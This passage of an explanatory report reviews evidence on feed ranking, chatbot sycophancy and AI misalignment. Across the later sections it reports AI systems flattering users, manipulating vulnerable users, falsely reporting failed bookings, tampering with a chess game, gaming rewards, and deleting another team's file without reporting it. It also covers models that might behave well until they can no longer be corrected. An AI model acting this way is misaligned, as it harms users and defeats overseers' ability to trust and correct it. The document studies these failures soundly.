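This is the clearest evidence that the order of a feed can affect how people feel about their opponents. Moving the posts up the feed had the opposite effect to moving them down, and three-quarters of participants hadn't noticed any change to their experience of X. The size of the changes in warmth is uncertain, however, and the true effect of removing hostile posts could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4 degrees.

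Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of the shift to about three years of change in the average American's feelings. They measured warmth the day after the trial ended, so the comparison doesn't show whether the shift lasted. By then, the changes in anger and sadness no longer appeared in people's accounts of the week.

Gauthier and colleagues found no change in affective polarisation when people switched X's algorithm on or off. The results are compatible, because switching between a chronological and an algorithmic feed also changes posts that aren't hostile, and doesn't remove nine-tenths of the hostile ones. A ranking program can make people feel colder towards their opponents if it promotes enough hostile posts, but that doesn't mean X's program did so, on balance, in 2023.

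### What a calmer feed costs the platform

Piccardi and colleagues found that changing how many hostile posts people saw had no significant effect on how much they used X, liked posts or shared them. But the trial was too small and short to show that platforms could make feeds less hostile without losing engagement. People who saw more hostile posts reshared 1.07% of what they saw, compared with 0.52% in their control group, and even this doubling could have been due to chance.

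A longer trial did find a drawback to hiding toxic text. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) recruited 742 people, mostly through advertisements on Twitter. After a two-week baseline, a browser extension hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from half of them for six weeks. It hid about 7% of posts, comments and replies, and reduced the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%.

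People who saw less toxic content spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook in the browser, a fall of 9%. They also saw 27% fewer advertisements there and 6% fewer on Twitter. At average advertising prices, the estimated loss of revenue was $440 in total, or about 60 cents per participant over the six weeks. For 100 million similar users, that would be roughly $60 million. The participants were heavy desktop users, so the figure for a whole platform could be quite different.

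The same people spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, particularly social media such as Reddit, where the extension didn't hide anything. This gives companies another reason to hesitate before hiding such content themselves, since a platform that does so alone may lose users' time to its competitors.

Users can engage less without losing something they valued. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. When participants were asked how much they would need to be paid to read similar posts again, there were signs that they wanted more for a hateful post than a neutral one. Swearing made no difference to the amount, and people found the profane post more entertaining than a milder version. Hiding everything a program labels toxic would therefore remove some posts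 that people enjoy along with others they would pay to avoid.

Kalra (2024) tested a much less targeted approach, removing ranking altogether. The experiment covered 5 million users of a large Indian platform similar to TikTok and replaced the ranked feed with random posts for some of them. Exposure to posts attacking minorities fell by 27%, but use of the platform fell by 35%. If the 27% refers to the total number of hateful posts people saw, the drop in use could explain it, and such posts may even have made up a slightly larger share of what people still viewed. A company that wants to reduce hateful content is probably better off identifying it and moving it down the feed, as Piccardi and colleagues did.

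### When a changed opinion is a harm

Gauthier and colleagues showed that a feed can change political opinions, but their trial can't establish whether the change harmed anyone. Newspapers, sermons and conversations with friends also change opinions, and most people don't consider that harmful. A conservative might think that users who switched the algorithm on had finally heard arguments the news media had kept from them, while a liberal might think the feed had misled them.

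There are several ways to argue that a change of opinion is harmful without taking a political side. One is to argue that the feed led people to believe something false. The trial offers little evidence on this, because its questions were mostly about priorities and judgements rather than facts. Another is to argue that people would object if they understood what had changed their minds. The findings on stated preferences give this some support, since people said they would rather not see many of the political posts that Twitter's algorithm picked. But neither Milli and colleagues nor Gauthier and colleagues asked whether users regretted any change in their views.

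A third argument is that if one company's ranking moves millions of people in the same direction, its owner has a kind of political power that nobody voted for, even if each user is content with their own views. This is a reasonable worry about who controls the feed, and it would apply equally if the feed had moved people to the left.

The anger and sadness in Piccardi and colleagues' trial are easier to classify as harm, because most people would rather not feel them. Still, some anger is a fitting response to the news, and the change while scrolling was only five points on a 100-point scale. The harm to each person is small, but it affects a very large audience.

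### What trials of individuals can miss

Clementson's point that both groups in an experiment draw on the same stock of posts applies to anything else that affects both groups equally. If feeds have coarsened political debate for everyone, a participant with a chronological feed is still exposed to the coarser debate. Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, told Science Media Centre Spain that journalists and politicians carry what happens on X into newspapers, television and other networks. What happens on X can therefore also affect people who never open the app.

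Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that people who saw less toxic content also wrote posts and comments that were 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter, although the extension did not edit what they wrote. In a trial, only the contacts of a few hundred people benefit from these milder posts. If a platform hid toxic content from everyone, all users would also benefit from each other's milder posts, so the total effect could be larger than the trial suggests.

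Slow effects are just as hard to detect. Affective polarisation among Americans rose by about 1.1 standard deviations between 1978 and 2020, or 0.03 a year on average. Even if Facebook's feed had caused the entire rise at that pace, which is implausible, three months of exposure would account for only about 0.007 standard deviations, roughly a quarter of the smallest change Guess and colleagues could have detected. Their result rules out a fast effect but not a slow one that adds up over decades.

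Feeds may not have a slow effect on polarisation. Polarisation in America was rising long before social media existed, and it hasn't risen consistently in other rich countries where people use the same platforms. Blaming feeds for the trend requires another kind of evidence, such as comparisons between countries or periods.

Averages also hide rare but serious harm. For example, a feed might raise the risk of a mental health crisis from 1 in 1,000 users to 2 in 1,000. In a trial with 2,500 people in each group, researchers would expect five crises in one group and two or three in the other, a difference that could easily occur by chance. They would need around 47,000 participants for a good chance of detecting it. Yet the feed would cause 20,000 extra crises among 20 million users.

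### Young people's mental health

Rare harm matters most in the debate about teenagers, where the trials described so far are of little help. The trials by Milli and colleagues, Piccardi and colleagues and the Meta project admitted only adults, and the average participant in Gauthier and colleagues' trial was about 50. A finding of no significant effect on the wellbeing of middle-aged people who follow politics on X is very weak evidence of how TikTok affects a 14-year-old.

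Some of the best evidence that social media can harm young people comes from Facebook's early years. The site opened to American colleges in stages from 2004, so the economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin could compare students at colleges that had it with students at colleges that didn't yet. They found that its arrival worsened students' mental health by a little under 0.1 standard deviations on average, and they attribute this mainly to students comparing themselves unfavourably with others.

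Trials in which researchers pay adults to leave Facebook have found effects in the same direction. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports both effects. It also explains why such trials are useful. Many surveys link heavy use of social media to anxiety and depression, but this may be because unhappy people use it more.

However, surveys show only a weak link between digital technology use and wellbeing. The psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed data on more than 350,000 adolescents in Britain and the United States, and found that technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the differences in their wellbeing. This is good evidence against the idea that screens explain most teenage unhappiness, but weaker evidence against harm from particular apps, because the figure covers everything from television to homework and an average could hide severe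 harm to a few.

None of these studies isolates the effect of ranking. Someone who leaves Facebook gives up messages, photographs and conversations with relatives as well as the ranked feed. The college study is even weaker evidence about ranking, because Facebook reached those colleges before it launched its news feed in September 2006. If the site harmed students before then, an engagement-ranked feed wasn't the cause. Ranking may have made matters worse since, but the study can't show that.

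TikTok's test of its safer feed comes closest to the experiment needed to measure how ranking affects mental health. TikTok randomised the ranking itself, included minors, and had a control group large enough to reveal rare outcomes if the company recorded them. No data of this kind are public. Social media probably harms the mental health of some young people, but nobody has shown publicly how much of this harm comes from ranking.

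### What is established about systems of this ability

The ranking programs in these studies predicted how people would react to posts and sorted the posts by those predictions. The data from X are from 2023 and 2024, before the company rebuilt its feed around a transformer. Programs with this limited ability showed users angrier and more partisan posts than they would have seen from just the accounts they chose to follow. Introducing one to people who hadn't been using it changed their political opinions and what they later read.

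Some of the effects didn't even require predictions about individual readers. Piccardi and colleagues added hostile posts to people's feeds, choosing them at random from the hostile posts in other participants' feeds that suited the reader's politics. They needed a language model to recognise hostility, but no system to predict what would upset a particular person. The added posts made readers angrier and colder towards the other party.

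None of these trials comes close to showing severe harm. The harm that researchers have measured directly is small and short-lived for each person, and it matters mainly because so many people use these feeds. Harm to society is plausible but unproven, because neither the large trials that found no effect nor the smaller ones that found some can measure changes that affect everyone over many years.

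## Chatbots trained on user approval

Unlike a feed, which can only order posts that other people have written, a chatbot writes the content itself. It can also answer a user's objections, and it may have earlier messages showing that the user is lonely or ill. Companies train chatbots partly on the thumbs-up or thumbs-down that users give to an answer, a signal much like the one used to train feeds. This makes chatbots a useful middle case between ranking programs and the agents that broke into companies' systems in 2026.

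### How ratings can reward flattery

A chatbot starts as a model trained to predict text in an enormous collection of writing. Its developer then trains it on examples of good answers, and after that by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a question, the developer's software scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score combines several reward signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists, among others, whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The developer chooses how much each signal counts, as X does with likes and replies.

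Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear instead of what is accurate or good for them. Training rewards it if users prefer agreeable answers to accurate ones and their ratings count for enough. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to put her savings into her cousin's restaurant. An honest answer explains the risks, while a flattering one praises her courage. The training score adds the developer's own measure of quality to the chance of a thumbs-up, multiplied by a weight w:

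score = quality + w × approval

| | Quality | Approval | Score if w = 0.5 | Score if w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.3 |
| Flattering answer | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.4 |

With these invented numbers, the flattering answer scores higher than the honest one when w is above 0.75. The developer never asked for flattery, and the honest answer is still better by the developer's own measure of quality.

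Ratings are useful because, as OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the woman gives her rating within seconds, and she may not find out for two years whether the restaurant fails.

### A chatbot that learned whom to manipulate

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took this kind of training to an extreme in simulation. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 8 billion parameters. That is small for a chatbot, but about 170 times the size of the network that ranked X's feed in 2023. Other language models played the users and rated the chatbot's replies. The researchers trained the chatbot on those ratings, let it talk to more simulated users, and repeated the cycle.

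Some simulated users wanted encouragement for drug use, theft or violence and rewarded the chatbot for giving it. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging them. In another setting, a booking tool failed without the user seeing the failure, and the chatbot learned to report that the booking had gone through.

In one version of the experiment, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise them from hints in their background that they were gullible or dependent on it. It gave those users harmful encouragement and everyone else suitable advice. This result is more informative than one in which all users reward bad behaviour, since a model would be expected to learn to please them.

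Suppose 1,000 users ask for encouragement to do something harmful, and 980 of them approve only of honest advice while 20 approve only of encouragement. A chatbot that is honest with everyone gets 980 thumbs-up, and one that encourages everyone gets 20. A chatbot that can tell the two groups apart can get all 1,000 by encouraging only the 20. One that can't tell them apart would do best by being honest with everyone, so in this case the harm to the 20 depends on the chatbot's ability to recognise them.

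The safeguards the researchers tried worked poorly. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful encouragement, even when the examples made up three-quarters of the data. When a second model removed bad conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of their trips instead. The chatbot that targeted 2% of users looked no different from the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

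The chatbot learned all this from conversations of one or two turns, so it didn't need the long-term planning that caused the largest shifts in users' tastes in simulated feeds. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned similar behaviour.

However, no real person took part, and the researchers designed the simulated users to reward harm. The experiment shows what this training can do if some users behave that way, but not how many real users do. Later research on real products and real people provides good evidence that users reward flattery, but much less evidence that chatbots single out vulnerable individuals.

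### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew it within days.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory and fresher data. Another change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This is like raising w in the restaurant example, although OpenAI's account doesn't give the real weights.

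Before launching the GPT-4o update, OpenAI ran automated tests, which generally looked good, and an A/B test, in which a small number of users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of the tests required for a launch measured it. OpenAI gave the automated and A/B test results more weight than the expert testers' concerns and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

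The A/B test was badly suited to catching sycophancy because it measured whether users liked the model's answers. The update had trained the model partly to be liked, so a sycophantic model would do well on the test.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had noticed a problem and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. The company admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when other metrics are good.

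OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't report testing how much each change contributed, so the new rating signal is a likely but unproven cause. The company plainly didn't want this result, so the model was misaligned with its owner as well as its users. OpenAI's own testers had warned it, but it had no measurement it could use to check whether they were right.

### Models tuned to win customers and votes

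Companies can also train models directly on commercial success. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two open models with 8 billion parameters, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about news stories. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between two versions of each message. The researchers trained the models on the winning versions and, in a second method, also on the audience's reasons for its choices. GPT-4o then checked the messages for harmful content.

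The table gives results for the second method. A win rate of 50% means the audience liked the trained and untrained models equally.

| Task | Model | Win rate after training | Messages with false claims, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
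| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six rows, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. Populist language in campaign statements and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media also increased for both models. The falsehoods could be small. One trained model's post gave a bombing's death toll as 80, but the news story had said at least 78.

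But success and dishonesty didn't always go together. Llama's social media posts became more popular and more accurate. Qwen's sales pitches became hardly more popular and only slightly less accurate, with misleading pitches rising from about 9 to 13 out of 1,024. The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look clearer than it was, because it pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. Those figures come from different training runs, and the first is a gain in win rate rather than in sales.

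El and Zou also showed pairs of pitches to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). Training therefore did make the pitches more persuasive, but the test didn't show whether false claims were the reason. Few of the pitches contained false claims, so most of the gain probably had other causes.

### What flattery does to the person asking

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often chatbots flatter people and how the flattery affects them. The researchers first gave 11 models questions from people seeking advice. One set came from a Reddit forum where users describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose 2,000 posts in which the forum had voted that the poster was in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The models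 also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

The paper's main figure is that AI affirmed users "49% more often than humans". This seems to mean 49 percentage points, since the human rate on the Reddit posts was zero by design. The models tested included GPT-4o and others of its generation, so the rates may not hold for current models.

Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested the effects. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had set the chatbot to either endorse or disapprove of the participant's actions.

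| | Sycophantic chatbot compared with the critical one |
|---|---|
| Belief in being in the right | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 10% lower |
| Rating of the answers' quality | 9% higher |
| Willingness to use the chatbot again | 13% higher |

People therefore preferred the version that made them less willing to apologise. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones. In one experiment, participants who believed the advice came from a person trusted it more than those who believed it came from AI, but it influenced both groups about equally.

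The experiments had no neutral chatbot, because participants often took neutral replies as agreement. Some of the gap may come from the critical chatbot making people doubt themselves. No outsider judged the real conflicts, so some of the participants who felt more strongly that they were right may have been right. The experiments with invented conflicts avoid that problem because outsiders had judged the user to be in the wrong, and the effects there were larger. All three experiments measured people's views shortly after they read the replies, so they don't show whether anyone's relationships suffered.

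### Patterns in 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for more serious harm in real use. The team, which included Anthropic staff, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. A Claude model rated whether each conversation could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgement with the chatbot's, or lead them to act against their own values. Using a model meant that researchers didn't have to read private messages.

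The most common severe pattern was the first, which the researchers call reality distortion potential. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In typical examples, users came to believe that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, and Claude told them the evidence confirmed it. Claude usually agreed with a false belief the user had brought to the conversation, and seldom invented one itself. The belief then grew during the conversation.

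The risk was concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate level of one of the three patterns, compared with under 1% of those about software.

In 0.048% of all conversations, users showed signs of having adopted a false belief. Some of these users ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In another 0.018%, users showed signs of having acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message Claude had written and then regretting it.

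User ratings show how such behaviour could survive training. In a separate set of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with at least a moderate level of any of the three patterns got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which the user had adopted a false belief, presumably because the user didn't know it was false. Ratings were below average only when users had acted on the chatbot's advice or judgement and could regret it.

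Many developers now train chatbots with a preference model, a program that learns to predict which answers people would choose, rather than with raw ratings alone. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts to elicit bad behaviour, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. The chosen answers were disempowering about as often as the full set, so the preference model did little to increase or reduce the problem, at least on these prompts.

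### One conversation in a thousand

A rate below one in a thousand sounds reassuring until it is multiplied by the number of conversations:

cases = rate × conversations

At the reported rate of 0.076%, the pattern would occur 760,000 times in a billion conversations. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week in the spring of 2025, so two conversations each would make a billion in a week.

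But 760,000 is not the number of people harmed, because the 0.076% rate counts conversations that could distort someone's beliefs, whether or not they did, and one person in a crisis may have dozens of them. The rate also comes from Claude, and other chatbots have different users and behave differently.

Errors in the ratings matter more when a pattern is this rare. The automatic ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but a conversation rated "severe" that a person would have called "moderate" counts as agreement by that standard. If half of the severe ratings were too high in this way, the total would fall to 380,000. On the other hand, the method could detect a changed belief only if the user revealed it in the same conversation, so it will have missed some people who were misled.

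This calculation starts from a better number than Vendrov and Nixon's estimate for feeds, because Sharma and colleagues counted a pattern in real conversations. The harm per case is still a guess.

### The states' lawsuits

At least 11 US states sued OpenAI over ChatGPT between June and November 2026. Florida was first, and its attorney general's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. California and Oregon had also sued by 17 November, as reported in Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) and Campbell's *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety* (2026).

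The eight October suits claim that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it for longer (Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026)). This allegation closely matches the research on sycophancy. The states allege that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged some users to harm themselves or others. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from telling their parents what they had told it, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The states want penalties and court orders requiring OpenAI to change the product.

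OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, and that no system can be perfect. It pointed to parental controls and reminders to take breaks, and said it would work with states on rules for the whole industry (Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026)). OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and Fortune notes that all the incidents in the October suits may have happened before then. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, found that some of the new version's protections don't work as intended.

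These are allegations, and the number of states is weaker evidence than it seems. The eight October complaints share lawyers and long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*), so they didn't come from eight independent investigations.

The claim about design is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update, in which the sycophancy was a side effect that the company removed. Both could be partly true, since a company can want an agreeable product to keep customers and still be surprised by how agreeable it becomes. Internal documents would help settle what OpenAI knew and wanted.

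### What a chatbot can do that a feed can't

Dagon suspected that irresistible content might have to start from scratch for each susceptible person. A chatbot does start from scratch, because it writes every reply for one reader. If a man suspects that his neighbours are watching him, a feed can show him videos about surveillance, but a chatbot can explain why his neighbour's new camera fits the theory and respond when he has doubts.

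People also trust a chatbot in a way they seldom trust a feed, and a feed that makes them angry has no comparable authority over what they do next. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often called the sycophantic chatbot objective or fair, and in one experiment, flattery had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser objective. Some users asked Claude for permission to make everyday decisions.

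The same abilities could protect users. TikTok needed people to spot a dangerous pattern in what users were watching, but a chatbot can recognise distress in a single message and suggest a doctor or refuse to confirm a delusion. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained had to recognise vulnerable users to exploit them, and a chatbot with better training could use that skill to help them.

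The data on Claude suggest that it usually doesn't make severe false beliefs worse when people are in trouble. About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user, more than four times the rate of severe reality distortion potential. Even if every conversation with that potential had involved such a user, more than three-quarters of the conversations with severely vulnerable users would have been free of it. This doesn't show that Claude helped these users, because a reply can be unhelpful without reinforcing a delusion.

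Users can't count on a chatbot to keep behaving well after safety training. Williams and colleagues started with a safety-trained model that behaved well in almost every setting. After a few rounds of training on ratings that rewarded bad behavior, it behaved badly with the users who gave those ratings.

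## Whether more capable systems do more harm or less

A chatbot can mislead a particular person in ways that a feed can't, and even more capable systems may do more harm. But more capable systems also make fewer mistakes. Which effect is larger depends on how often a system misbehaves, how bad each case is, and how much people entrust to it.

### Rarer mistakes with more at stake

Suppose a company uses a weak AI system to settle £20 refund claims. The system gets half of them wrong, and each mistake wastes half the money, or £10. The company then buys a much better system that gets only 1% of its tasks wrong, and puts it in charge of £20,000 supply contracts. Each mistake still wastes half the money, which is now £10,000.

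expected harm per task = error rate × share lost × amount at stake

| | Error rate | Share lost | At stake | Expected harm per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak system on refunds | 50% | 50% | £20 | £5 |
| Strong system on contracts | 1% | 50% | £20,000 | £100 |
| Strong system on refunds | 1% | 50% | £20 | £0.10 |

The strong system makes mistakes a fiftieth as often but does 20 times as much harm per task, entirely because the company chose to give it tasks with more at stake. If it had handled refunds instead, it would have cut the harm to 10p per task. The company could have raised the stakes of each task to £1,000 before the harm matched the weak system's.

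The comparison reverses if the company counts money instead of tasks. The weak system wastes 25% of the money it handles, and the strong one wastes 0.5%. Someone could accurately cite these figures to argue either that more capable systems are safer or that they are more dangerous.

Rare mistakes are also harder to discover in advance. If the company tests the strong system on 50 contracts, there is a 60% chance that it will make no mistakes, and the managers may conclude that it is safe to leave unsupervised. They would probably have noticed the weak system's mistakes on the first or second refund.

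The worst cases can account for most of the harm. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports from users whose AI agents misbehaved. A language model rated 41% of the cases negligible, 38% minor, 17% significant and 3.4% severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. If a minor case cost £10, a significant one £1,000 and a severe one £100,000, the 121 severe cases would make up 95% of the total cost. Nobody has verified the reports, and people probably post more about dramatic failures. But if costs are similarly uneven in practice, a system that misbehaves half as often as its predecessor could still do more damage if enough of its failures were severe.

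### The boat that went in circles

In *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks* (2023), the philosopher Leonard Dung argues that both the chance of misalignment and the damage from it grow with ability. He starts with an agent that OpenAI trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. OpenAI rewarded the agent for points, which players earn by hitting targets along the course, and assumed that this would lead it to race. Instead, the agent found that it could score more by going in circles in one place, repeatedly crashing into a wall and another boat.

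Dung counts a system as misaligned only if it pursues a goal its designers didn't want, so he has to rule out incompetence as the cause of bad behavior. A chess program that loses to mediocre players may still be trying to win. The boat-racing agent is different because finding the trick is harder than racing normally, so a weaker agent might have missed it and raced as intended. Dung argues that when a system behaves worse because it is more capable, misalignment must be the cause.

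He expects several problems to get worse as AI systems become more capable. A more capable system can exploit smaller gaps between its reward and its designers' real goal. People will also find this harder to notice, since they can't easily judge work that is better than their own. If a system reasons better than every scientist, reviewers may not be able to tell its real discoveries from made-up ones. A system with situational awareness might work out that it should behave well until people can no longer correct it. Trial and error, which developers use to fix misaligned systems today, would then stop working.

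Dung has good reason to say that more capable systems will find more loopholes. His argument that they will also use them is weaker. The boat agent's only goal was to earn points, so it used any route that earned more. Developers train today's language models on many signals, including some that penalise cheating, so a model might recognise a shortcut and not take it.

### Sudden changes in behaviour

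In 2022, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, whose work Dung cites, gave slightly wrong rewards to agents of different abilities, similar to the one in the boat race. In one simulation, the agent drove a car joining a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys for everyone but rewarded the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small neural networks merged into the traffic, while those with larger networks stopped before the motorway and stayed there.

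An example with invented numbers shows why stopping earned more. Suppose there are 20 cars. If the agent merges, every car slows to 90 km/h, so the average speed is 90. If it never merges, one car stays at 0 and its driver never gets home, but the other 19 travel at 100, so the average is 95.

Pan's more capable agents often earned more of the wrong reward and did worse at the real task. In some simulations, performance on the real task fell suddenly once capability passed a certain point. A developer who had tested only the less capable agents would have had no warning of the drop. This is still a concern, since Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists sudden changes in capabilities and propensities with scale among the limitations of its own safety argument. But Pan's agents were small programs with a single fixed reward, so they are a poor guide to how often this happens in modern chatbots.

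*You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes a newer experiment with language models, in which Palisade Research told models to beat Stockfish, a chess engine far too strong for them. OpenAI's o3 tampered with the game in 88% of its runs, and in one case edited the file that stored the board. The older o1-preview tried to cheat in 36% of its runs. The two models differ in training as well as ability, so the gap doesn't show the effect of either one alone. Cheating was also the only way to win, which is unusual for the work people give to agents.

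CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, looked for agents that had solved hacking exercises by finding the answers online. It found three instances for GPT-5, one for o3 and none for nine other models. That fits the idea that cheating takes skill, but four cases are too few to establish a trend.

### Learning what people want and where they are weak

A system can also become more harmful by learning more about its users. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, modelled a program that picks one video a day for a user from 1,000 options. Five features of each video concern what the user enjoys, such as genre and story. Another five concern tricks that keep people watching, such as cliffhangers. The chance that the user watches to the end is

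e^(−ΔR² − Δp²)

ΔR is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and Δp is the distance between the video's tricks and the user's weaknesses. A good match on either makes the user more likely to keep watching. But the benefit to the user depends only on preferences:

benefit = 10 − 100ΔR²

A benefit of zero means the user would have been just as well off doing something else. In the invented example below, video A appeals to the user's tastes and video B to their weaknesses.

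| | ΔR² | Δp² | Chance of watching to the end | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video A | 0.05 | 0.60 | 52% | +5 |
| Video B | 0.20 | 0.05 | 78% | −10 |

A program that maximises completed views picks B. Gorman and Armstrong simulated 150 users and compared programs that started with different information. A program that had complete information about its user got a completed view about 77% of the time, and the user's average benefit was about −2.4. A program that always chose the video the user would most enjoy got a completed view 46% of the time, but the average benefit was about +3.

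Of two other programs, one knew only the user's preferences and the other knew only the user's weaknesses. They were equally good at getting views, but the one that knew the weaknesses did more harm. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that an AI system is more dangerous when it knows people's irrationalities than when it knows their values.

However, that difference faded over time. Each program learned what it was missing by observing which videos the user finished, so the one that began with preferences became worse for the user, and both moved towards −2.4. In this model, teaching a system people's values first would therefore only delay the harm. The program that benefited users in the long run had a different target.

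The model's assumption about what else the user could be doing determines whether the result is harm or only a smaller benefit. If the 10 in the formula were 15, even the program that exploited everything it knew would leave users better off than having no program, though worse off than the program that served their preferences. The model's ranking of the two programs is more convincing than its account of either one's effect on real people. Sycophancy is a real example of the same problem, because a chatbot that learns what flatters a user has learned one of that user's weaknesses.

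### Models that understand what people mean

More capable systems can also be better at working out what people want. Dung accepts this and gives the example of ChatGPT in early 2023, which produced false and offensive answers that human raters would have marked down. It hadn't generalized widely enough from its training, and a more capable model might have done so. Dung adds that misaligned systems tend to be less useful, so companies have a reason to fix or withhold them. That incentive is weaker for faults that customers like, such as flattery.

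Recent tests give this side of the argument some support. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures the share of runs in which agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

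| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, even though it broke into the UK AI Security Institute's well-defended network in every completed run. So a model can be very capable of cheating and still seldom do it. The estimates for individual models are rough (the plausible range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%), but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be explained by chance.

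The table doesn't show that greater ability makes models more honest, because the companies with the most capable models may also put the most work into training them not to cheat. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% for Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5, but both the model's ability and its training could have changed between the two. A more capable model might also recognise that it is being tested, or cheat in ways that testers miss. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers can't train on them, but that doesn't rule out either possibility.

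A fairer test would compare versions of the same model that were trained differently. Anthropic came close to this with its simplified version of the Hugging Face attack. No released Claude model carried out the attack, but one trained to exploit flaws often did. Training can therefore greatly change how often models of roughly equal ability carry out such an attack.

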